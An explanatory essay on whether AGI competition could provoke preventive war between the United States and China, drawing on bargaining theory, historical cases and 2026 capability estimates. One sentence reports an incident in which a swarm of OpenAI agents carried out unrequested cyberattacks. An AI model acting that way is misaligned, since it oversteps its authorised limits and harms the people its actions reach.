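# Preventive war and the risk of conflict as AGI approaches

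## What preventive war is and why AGI raises the question

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be in a weaker position later, even though no attack on it is imminent. Writers on international security now ask whether a nuclear-armed state would attack another to stop it from being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. The question mostly concerns the United States and China, which build nearly all of the most capable AI systems and could each do terrible damage to the other with nuclear weapons. Either country might attack, whether to stop a breakthrough by a rival that is ahead or to keep a rival that is behind from catching up.

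*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers for the research organisation RAND, contains differing views on how dangerous the race is and why. One contributor, the political scientist Karl Mueller, points out that an attack does not depend on AGI being as powerful as people fear, because leaders act on what they believe. Leaders who think a rival will soon be able to destroy their nuclear forces in a single blow may attack even if no AI could deliver such a blow.

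### Preventive and preemptive

The Greek historian Thucydides gave the classic account of a preventive war. He argued that Sparta went to war with Athens in 431 BC because Athenian power was growing and the Spartans feared it.

A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and Israeli leaders had concluded that war was close. According to *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), preemption makes sense only if striking first brings a military advantage, or if leaders believe it does. A state may choose preventive war without any such advantage, simply because it would rather fight this year than in ten years' time.

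Real wars can be hard to classify. Baliga and Sjöström note that scholars often cite the First World War as preemptive, because each power mobilised for fear that the enemy would otherwise strike a decisive first blow. They also note the historian Fritz Fischer's view that Germany wanted territory and markets all along. Other scholars see it as a preventive war, in which Germany fought Russia before Russia grew too strong.

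"Preventive attack" is a wider term than preventive war. It covers any forcible act meant to halt or delay a rival's programme, whether or not war follows. In 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, and Iraq did not go to war over it. A state attacking an AI programme could begin with acts it hopes to hide, such as corrupting software, damaging equipment or killing scientists. It could escalate to cutting the power to a data centre or hitting it with missiles, and the most extreme options are invasion and general war.

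Mueller observes that a big air or missile strike would be obvious, while cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination might stay covert, and that it is hard to deter an attacker by threatening punishment if nobody can be sure who it was. A government that would never knowingly start a war with a nuclear power might therefore still try sabotage. This could still lead to war if the government misjudged how the victim would respond.

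### Rising and declining powers

Political scientists had theories about war and shifting power long before anyone applied them to AI. In *World Politics* (1958), A. F. K. Organski introduced power-transition theory, which holds that peace is safest when one state is far ahead, and that war becomes likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order grows until it can match the leader. Many scholars at the time believed instead that an even balance between great powers keeps the peace. Organski also argued that the challenger usually starts the war. In *The War Ledger* (1980), he and Jacek Kugler tested the theory against the record of the strongest powers. They found major wars only where one contender was overtaking another, and in only about half of those cases.

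Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that major wars come from dominant states that see themselves in decline, especially when the decline looks steep and irreversible. Such a state still has a good chance of winning now but expects a worse one later. Copeland's leading case is Germany in 1914. It had the best army in Europe, and its leaders believed that Russian rearmament and railway building would put victory out of reach within a few years.

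China is the rising power in most economic and military comparisons, so Organski's theory points to Chinese ambitions as the danger, and Copeland's to American fears. An American AGI breakthrough would make China the state facing a sudden decline, and Copeland's reasoning would then apply to Beijing. Both theories also deal with growth in population, industry and armies over decades, whereas specialists measure a lead in AI in months.

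Graham Allison popularized these ideas in *Destined for War* (2017), under the name "Thucydides's Trap". His team looked for cases since about 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found 16, of which 12 ended in war. Baliga and Sjöström use a similar name, the "Thucydides trap", for the underlying logic, in which a state attacks a growing rival because no deal made today can bind that rival once it is strong.

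The main objection to the count of 12 in 16 concerns the choice of cases. Rivalries that ended in a great war are famous, and changes of rank that passed quietly are easy to overlook, so a list like Allison's will tend to include too many wars. Allison says the list aims to cover every case, not a sample. But that still requires deciding which states counted as "ruling" and "rising", and in which period, and critics such as Steve Chan, in *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020), dispute those decisions. Using the figure as a rate of preventive war is also a problem, because the 12 include the Pacific war, which Japan, the rising power on Allison's list, began by attacking the United States in 1941. The only two cases after 1945 are the Cold War and the rise of reunified Germany in Europe. Both involve nuclear-armed states, and neither led to war between the rivals.

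### AGI and what goes into it

Researchers define AGI in many ways, but according to the RAND papers, most definitions describe a system that does valuable tasks at or above human level, across a wide range of work, and with some autonomy. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive work, including militarily important work such as designing weapons and breaking into computer networks.

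An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 how a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and so on. This possibility is the main reason AGI worries people who study preventive war. If AI progress speeds up further progress, a country a few months ahead at the right moment might end up much further ahead, and its rival would have little time to respond.

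Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. It is expensive, physical and hard to hide, so an attacker could find it more easily than any other part of an AI programme. Training produces weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weights can be copied like any other file, so a model can be stolen, and it can survive the destruction of the building where it was trained.

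### The US–China contest in December 2026

American companies still lead in frontier AI, the development of the most capable systems, but the size of the lead depends a good deal on who measures it. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested V4 Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek itself chose, the lag had appeared to be only two months. CAISI rates models on a scale where every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the DeepSeek model 800, so the American model's odds were about twelve times better. The two were nearly level on competition mathematics, but on a set of hard hacking challenges GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek's model an estimated 32%.

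Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reached a similar figure over a longer period. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Other measures show a much closer race. Stanford HAI (2026) reported ratings from Arena, a leaderboard where people compare and vote on different models' answers. In March, Anthropic's best model stood at 1,503 and Alibaba's at 1,449. By the usual chess rating formula, voters would prefer the American model's answer about 58% of the time. Business Today (2026) quoted Stanford's conclusion that the performance gap had "effectively closed". Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that in July a model from Beijing-based Moonshot AI all but erased the American lead, after passing the best Anthropic and OpenAI models in Arena's front-end coding tests.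 *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had shrunk to about 3%, and a Tsinghua University dean who put it at two to three months.

A government thinking about war would care more about hacking than about web design, and the American lead looks larger in hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American testers found Moonshot's model significantly below the newest frontier models. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the output of another. The American lead in released models seems to be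 four to nine months. The companies also have unreleased models, which outsiders cannot compare.

The American lead is hard to project for two reasons. The first is compute, where America is far ahead. The Decoder, reporting on a policy paper by Anthropic, gives an estimate that chips from Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will provide only 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The second is how much of China's progress depends on American technology. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, staff and data from what they gain through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If much of China's progress comes from smuggling, distillation and espionage, Washington could widen the gap by closing those routes, and Chinese leaders would see it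 widen.

AI is meanwhile taking over more of the work of building AI. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company is improving its models roughly twice as fast as it did earlier, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times.

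The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies, that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising over the next year. A doubling is well short of an intelligence explosion, but it is the kind of early sign a worried rival would look for, and METR has published it.

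In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI's growing ability to build its successors, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The last step of the plan is an attempt at coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. As quoted and summarised in *The Race to What* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei warns that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", since projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party could then dominate democracies militarily, and argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejected a pause, arguing that authoritarian states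 must not build powerful AI first, but welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown. That is far more than the American lead of a few months allows, so it would probably need a deal with China. If the talks failed, Lifland would have the United States develop AI as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down too.

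Bauschard objects that Amodei never explains how a better model would lead to military domination, when drones also need factories, minerals and trained crews. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming lead that Amodei wants, and cites FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. FP Analytics warned in 2025 that if Beijing came to believe American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent.

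## Why a declining state might fight instead of bargaining

A government that fears a rival's AI breakthrough could offer a deal before considering an attack. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why deals that would prevent war fail. Even the winner of a war loses lives and money, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever the war would have settled.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1, such as a territory. The stronger state has a 0.7 probability of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and each side would suffer losses worth 0.1 from the fighting. War is then worth 0.6 to the stronger state and 0.2 to the weaker one. Any division that gives the stronger state between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both better off than a war would. That range is 0.2 wide, which equals the two states' combined losses from war, so some acceptable deal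 exists whenever war causes any losses.

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach a deal. First, they may bluff, because each government knows more about its own strength and determination than the other does and has an incentive to exaggerate them. Second, a state cannot bind itself not to exploit the power it will have later, because no world government exists to enforce such a promise. Fearon traces preventive war to this second reason, the commitment problem.

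Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a prize two countries cannot share does not explain war by itself. AGI may look like such a prize. The rivals could still compromise by drawing lots for it, with each side's chance in the draw equal to its chance of winning the war, and both would avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser of the draw would have no reason to accept the result, so this too is a commitment problem.

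### A deal over two periods

An example simplified from Fearon's and Powell's models shows how a power shift can leave no deal that both sides would keep. Two states divide a good worth 1 in each of two periods, today and tomorrow. The declining state would win a war today with probability pH, and tomorrow with the lower probability pL. War reduces the declining state's payoff by cA and the rising state's by cB, and whoever wins a war today takes everything in both periods.

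If the declining state fights today, it can expect 2pH − cA.

The rising state wants to avoid this war, so it offers as much as it can. Today it can hand over everything, which is worth 1. Tomorrow it will be stronger and could get 1 − pL − cB by fighting, so it will not accept less than that, whatever it has promised. The declining state can therefore count on at most pL + cB tomorrow. This makes the best possible peace worth 1 + pL + cB to the declining state.

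The declining state fights if 2pH − cA is greater than 1 + pL + cB. Rearranged, the condition for war is:

2pH − pL − (cA + cB) > 1

Here are three cases in which the declining state starts with a 0.7 chance of winning.

| Chance of winning tomorrow (pL) | Combined cost of war (cA + cB) | Left side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | War |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Peace |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Peace |

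Doubling the cost of war is enough to keep the peace, and so is a smaller loss of power.

In the case that ends in war, some deals would leave both states better off. If each side loses 0.1 by fighting, war today is worth 1.3 to the declining state and 0.5 to the rising one. Suppose the rising state gives up everything today and promises the declining state 0.35 tomorrow. The declining state would get 1.35 and the rising state 0.65, so both would gain. But tomorrow the rising state could get 0.8 by fighting, so it would no longer accept 0.65. The declining state can foresee this, so it attacks today.

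Powell shows that the same rule applies to many situations, including civil wars and coups. Bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side can gain by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. The example also understates the risk of war, because it assumes a government would hand over everything in dispute, which no real government would do. With a smaller offer, a smaller power shift would be enough to cause war.

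### Why a lasting lead raises the pressure

So far tomorrow has counted exactly as much as today. An AGI lead might last for decades, while the time left before the breakthrough could be a matter of months. Let W be the weight of everything after the power shift compared with the time before it. If each side pays the costs of war only once, the condition for war becomes:

pH + W(pH − pL) − (cA + cB) > 1

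In the peaceful case from the bottom row of the table, the declining state's chance falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and war costs 0.2 in all. The left side is 0.9 when W is 1, but it rises to 1.3 when W is 2, and the state fights. The state switches to fighting when W passes 1.25, so the future needs to count for only a quarter more than the present. Even a fall from 0.7 to 0.6 leads to war once W is above 5. The rising state can offer compensation only while it is still weak, and if that time is short compared with what follows, no compensation is large enough. For the same reason, a slow power shift is less dangerous than a fast one of the same size.

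Fearon's own model runs for an unlimited number of periods. The rising state's chance of winning goes from p1 to p2, the declining state's cost of war is c, and each period counts for a fraction δ of the one before it. War follows if:

δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

If δ is 0.9, the cost of war is multiplied by only 0.01. A rise from 0.3 to 0.4 in the rival's chance of winning would then justify war unless the war cost more than six times what is at stake in a single period. The cost has so little weight because the rising state makes all the demands in this model. It will later use the declining state's reluctance to fight to get a better deal, so a declining state that keeps the peace today mostly postpones its loss.

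This result depends on the damage from war being temporary. In one of Powell's versions, war permanently destroys a fraction d of what is in dispute. When states care a lot about the future, the declining state fights only if the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, is greater than d. A fall of about 0.11 is enough if war destroys a tenth, but no fall is big enough if war destroys half or more. This is why the threat of nuclear retaliation matters so much. A permanent AGI lead makes war more tempting only if the attacker expects to recover from the war.

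Powell also describes a motive for war that doesn't require a shift in power. A state may fight because deterring a rival indefinitely would cost more than eliminating the threat once. A government could see an endless AI race this way. But AI spending, unlike missile spending, also brings in revenue, so the comparison with an ordinary arms race is weak.

### The later peace

In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects the rival to attack later. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had kept Kuwait and then conquered Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to pressure American leaders. They went to war partly to prevent that.

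Bas and Coe (2016) reach a similar result in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, which models two states that bargain while one of them tries to build nuclear weapons. They prove in the appendix that no war happens once the builder succeeds, so all the danger of war comes before the weapon exists. After the builder succeeds, the two sides strike a new bargain, and the other state's share falls to its new chance of winning plus the builder's cost of war, the same as pL + cB in the two-period example.

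Chinese leaders could have reason to fight if they expected an American lead in AGI to mean worse terms on Taiwan, trade and the South China Sea for as long as it lasted, even if they did not believe the United States planned to invade. An American promise never to attack would do little to ease that fear. American leaders facing a Chinese breakthrough would have similar worries about their alliances in Asia.

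Fearon's main historical illustration is Germany in 1914, which Copeland treats as a declining power. German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans and break up Austria-Hungary, even without attacking. Fearon thinks a Russian promise to hold back would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making, since Austria would have had to tolerate more Russian pressure once the Russian army had grown.

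### Uncertainty about the rival's programme

In the two-period example, both governments know exactly how power will shift, but no government knows that about AI. It also matters that AI power comes from investment that governments and companies choose to make, whereas older theories mostly dealt with populations and economies that grow on their own.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies power shifts that a state brings about deliberately by arming. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming, and peace holds. If the rival cannot see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the result once it is too late to stop. The rival knows this and may attack on weak evidence. Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to be fought against states that are not arming. Their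 main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

Bas and Coe add time to the analysis. The observing state watches the programme through imperfect intelligence and waits to attack until success seems imminent, because war is destructive and the programme may stall. But both progress and its discovery depend on chance, so the builder may succeed before anyone notices, or the observer may attack a programme that was nowhere near success. Bas and Coe show that surprises, crises and "mistaken" wars can follow even when everyone acts rationally.

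Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017), a summary of Bas and Coe's work, warns that better intelligence, a possible remedy, can have unintended effects, as can sabotage and the ability to attack. A policy that discourages one state from seeking a nuclear bomb may encourage another, so governments have to judge each policy by its effect on every state that might build one.

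Satellites can photograph an AI data centre under construction, but they cannot show how capable an unreleased model is or whether researchers have found a better training method. There is also no agreed sign that AGI is close, whereas a nuclear programme has to produce enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb, which inspectors can measure. A government watching a foreign AI company would therefore have much less to go on in deciding when to attack.

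In RAND papers with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a long, murky period before AGI is the main danger, and that a faster, more open race could be safer because rivals would know more about each other's progress. This would help prevent mistaken wars, but not the war in the two-period example, where both sides know everything and fight anyway. Powell makes a related point about Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted and became readier to fight as it grew surer. Clear evidence that a rival was about to reach AGI could also make a state readier to fight.

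### Root's games

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper from June, applies game theory to the United States and China. In its first game, a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate. But sabotage is the dominant strategy, meaning that each country does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage.

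The Prisoner's Dilemma goes back to work at RAND in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple example with nuclear weapons. Building them costs a country 1, but a country that builds them alone can take 2 from its rival, for a net gain of 1. If both build, each loses 1, and if neither builds, both get 0. Each country does better by building, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had built.

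Mutual sabotage follows from this ranking of outcomes if the two countries choose once and cannot make an enforceable agreement. For sabotage to be dominant, a country must gain more by setting back a cooperative rival than it loses in growth, and must be worse off when only the rival sabotages than when both do. If retaliation were severe or sabotage rarely worked, the ranking could change and mutual sabotage would no longer follow. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, questions whether sabotage would work, arguing that neither country could credibly threaten a rival's AI effort on the necessary scale without using nuclear weapons.

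Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each of these makes the competition worse, even repeated play, which usually helps players in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate because a player who cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. Fearon describes a situation where this threat does not work. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and the victim of a successful ambush cannot punish the attacker later. A rival that expected AGI to give the winner permanent control might see its own position the same way.

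Fearon also shows that a first-strike advantage makes peace impossible to enforce when it exceeds the combined cost of war. The advantage is the difference between a state's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it strikes second. If a state would win with probability 0.65 by attacking first and 0.4 by waiting, the difference is 0.25, so if war costs 0.2 in total, no promise to hold back is believable. Fearon doubts that any real war began for this reason alone. Leaders in July 1914 greatly overrated the advantage of attacking first, but they had already lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

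Root's last game includes dangers that grow over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI, its spread to other actors, and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend). These dangers could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate against the spread of AGI. So even in Root's paper, the outcome depends on how dangerous each government thinks AGI would be to itself. A government that expects to control its own AGI has much less reason to cooperate than one that fears it.

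### Bargaining over AI itself

A rising state that fears a preventive attack could offer to rise more slowly. States sometimes limit their power by creating demilitarised zones or giving up weapons programmes, and Chadefaux's *Bargaining over power* (2011) asks why they do not always do so. In its model, power shifts never cause war if the two sides can freely negotiate over the things that make them powerful. Game Theory 101's *How do negotiations convince states to give up nuclear weapons programs?* applies the same argument to nuclear weapons. A declining state may persuade its rival not to build them by threatening war or, if the threat is not enough, by offering concessions. Anyone who predicts a war over AGI therefore has to explain why this kind of bargaining would fail too.

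Fearon gives a historical example of bargaining that worked. Under the old European practice of "compensation", a great power that gained territory would sometimes let its rivals gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack it. The AI equivalent might be for the leading country to slow down, or to share chips or models with its rival.

Bargaining can fail because anything one side hands over could make the other more dangerous. Baliga and Sjöström call this "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave and so gave them the means to come back. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands he wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns thought he would use them to demand more. The Winter War followed. Fearon notes that the trap leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession greatly changes the balance of power.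 By this standard, chips are fairly safe to trade, because a country can sell them in small batches and stop. The weights of a frontier model are much riskier, because a copy hands over the whole model at once and nobody can take it back.

Verification is a bigger obstacle to an agreement. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the RAND papers, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI are often the same systems, so inspectors checking on military uses would need access to a country's commercial and military secrets. Countries are less likely to agree the more they have to reveal. An American promise to slow down would also have to bind several competing companies, and Chinese officials would have to believe that it did.

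Timing also makes deals harder to reach. In later work on nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe find that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would happen without one. Deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and unlikely in between. A late deal has to be more generous because the builder is giving up more. It also depends on the threat of immediate war, whereas sanctions can enforce an early deal. A state that expects a generous offer later will therefore turn down an early one and keep building. If the same holds for AI, both governments might put off serious talks until AGI looked close, when rapid progress could leave them very little time to reach a deal.

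### Whether leaders reason this way

Historians have often found preventive motives for war. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious and thinks that in most cases the preventive motive probably works by adding to other causes of war. In July 1914, for example, German leaders feared Russia but seem at first to have hoped that it would back down. The preventive motive made them more willing to gamble.

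Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested the theory in a laboratory with a two-stage bargaining game much like the example above, in which the rising side's chance of winning grew between the stages. As the theory predicts, preventive wars were less common when the shift was smaller and when the rising side could bind itself to a promise. Communication and repeated play also reduced the number of wars, and high costs of fighting almost eliminated them in some versions of the game. The results are decent evidence that people understand the incentives, but weak evidence about presidents and generals, who have advisers, rivals at home and far more to lose.

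The models also usually assume, as Baliga and Sjöström note, that each country acts as a single person, nobody misjudges anything, and war settles the dispute for good. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the standard account never explains how fighting would solve the commitment problem. This objection is especially serious for AI. In the two-period example, the winner keeps everything from then on, but a state that bombed a few data centres would gain only the time its rival needed to rebuild. It would then face the same choice again, with an angrier rival.

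*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies the theory of preventive war to AGI and judges that war is unlikely in absolute terms. Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The two-period example suggests a reason. If the damage from war is 0.2 and the future counts the same as the present, even a state that expects to lose all its power will fight only if its chance of winning today is above 0.6. A country that already has AGI might well be that confident, but one that is behind probably would not be, although a very long-lasting loss of power could still lead it to fight at worse odds.

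The risk then depends on how much AGI would actually change a state's chances in a war. Fearon, who also contributed to the RAND papers, does not expect it to let either country escape nuclear retaliation. If he is right, war would remain enormously destructive however far ahead one side gets, and the remaining danger is the mistaken belief that Mueller warns of.

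## Whether an AGI lead would be decisive, and whether leaders think so

An AGI lead would be decisive if it let one state impose its will on its rivals. In the RAND papers by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists four things that advocates expect AGI to give a state: military and cyber power that nobody can defend against, defences that can stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and enough control over information to manipulate a rival's politics. He does not endorse the list. In 2025, he did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumed that economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely.

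### From a better model to usable power

Hacking is the quickest way to turn a better model into military power. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* describes a "splendid first cyber strike", in which an AI finds and exploits weaknesses in an enemy's networks faster than the enemy can fix them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests AI may have some of its earliest and largest effects on hacking, because hacking is entirely digital and developers can quickly feed results back into training.

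To use known flaws in a military strike, though, the attacker has to get into networks that may have no link to the internet, learn what each system does, stay hidden until the right moment, and then disable enough systems for long enough to matter. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair the same flaws. The 2025 paper collected nine arguments that hacking favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender.

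Fearon points out that a commander who suspects hackers are inside the system can't fully trust any complicated operation. If both sides have this problem, they may be more reluctant to start a war. The danger arises if only one side can clear every intruder from its own networks and shut down the other's communications. That could give it a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while, but Fearon doesn't know whether this scenario is realistic.

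New weapons take longer because, even if an AI designs a better drone in a day, engineers still have to build and test it, factories have to retool, and soldiers have to learn how to use it. Fearon therefore thinks the biggest military gains may go to whichever country uses AGI to make its arms industry much more productive, and doing that is partly a political and organisational problem. He also guesses that better targeting would help defenders more, because attackers expose themselves when they cross ground.

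A shield against nuclear attack would take even longer. It would need new sensors and thousands of interceptors, and a rival could watch much of the construction and prepare a response. Nobody could test the shield against a full-scale attack. Fearon, who expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, adds that a rival could smuggle bombs in instead of firing missiles.

Explosive growth depends on robots, factories, electricity and raw materials as well as AI. It would also have to continue for years before one country far outgrew the other. Suppose two economies start out equal, and AGI raises the leader's growth to 30% a year while its rival grows at 5%. After ten years, the leader's economy would be more than eight times as large. But if the rival gets AGI eight months after the leader and then grows just as fast, the leader's economy would end up only about 15% larger.

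China might also put a new model to work faster than the United States could. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei 2026) reports that more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China. It also cites a BloombergNEF estimate that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years.

To control a rival's politics, a state would have to get its messages past censors and platforms, persuade huge numbers of people, and keep them persuaded while their own government argued back. Fearon considers this fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce mostly distrust and division. But Chinese officials take the threat seriously. According to VandeHei, China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, warned publicly in September that AI could be used for "cognitive warfare against China", and the leadership worries most about AI turning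 against the regime. Chinese leaders could therefore give great weight to a capability that Fearon finds fanciful.

### The winner-take-all case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that an AGI lead would be decisive. Once AI can do research, he argues, the leading country will have billions of automated scientists and engineers, and a century of military progress could take less than a decade.

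His main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he thinks a few months might be enough, because the leader would have superhuman AI while its rival's was still at roughly human level. Superhuman hacking, limited drone swarms and new biological weapons might then be decisive even before the leader had rebuilt its armed forces. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors would find submarines and mobile missiles, tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands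 of interceptors for every enemy missile.

The Gulf War comparison supports the claim that a lead of years would be decisive better than the claim that a lead of months would be. If a century of progress takes ten years, a country needs a lead of two to three years to open a gap of 20 to 30 years. At that rate, the current American lead of about four to nine months would equal only three to eight years of ordinary progress. A lead of months would be decisive only if progress were much faster than that, or if something like hacking were enough by itself. Also, American forces in 1991 had already bought their weapons and trained with them, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

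Aschenbrenner doubted that an American lead would last without much better security. He expected China to build power plants faster than the United States and to steal the key algorithms, or even the weights of a finished AGI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes a similar view of the stakes. It was written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI. They write that a country that alone had superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs" (quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States must win the race by a comfortable margin, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to such a monopoly.

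### Why the case for racing is also a case for attacking

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should also expect the rival to consider an attack. They assume for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If so, American leaders have good reason to fear a Chinese project, but Chinese leaders have the same reason to fear an American one and to attack it before it succeeds.

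The threat of nuclear retaliation might not stop a rival from attacking. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the rival could expect a cyberattack or conventional strike to lead only to a limited war, and might prefer that risk to permanent insecurity.

They consider three conditions under which the United States could race without much risk of war, and find none of them reassuring:

- China might not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
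- The United States might hide how close it was. This is unlikely, because such a project would use so much energy and equipment and so many researchers.
- China might expect to win. This would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

The United States gains little by racing if China can steal American research. But if better security stops the theft, China loses its peaceful way of keeping up and has more reason to use force.

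Katzke and Futerman also reject the Prisoner's Dilemma that Root uses. They prefer a "trust dilemma", in which each country wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine.

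This result depends largely on the numbers chosen, which make winning the race worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman give another example, with the opposite result. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will race.

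*The Manhattan Trap* shows that the two premises are dangerous together, but it doesn't try to show that they are true. It also gives too little attention to the possibility that China is unworried. American companies might race for profit or prestige whatever China does, so there could be an American race even if the Chinese government saw no need to attack.

### Uneven progress and wide adoption

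Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be decisive only if it brought a sudden leap in military power and could defeat nuclear deterrents. If the gains were gradual, other states could see them coming and either interfere or develop their own.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that there will be no single moment when one country could impose its will on the others. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields. He thinks biology and strategic decision-making, for example, are so complex and subject to chance that more intelligence may not bring proportionate gains. Even where AI makes discoveries, he expects that people will need years to test them and manufacture the results.

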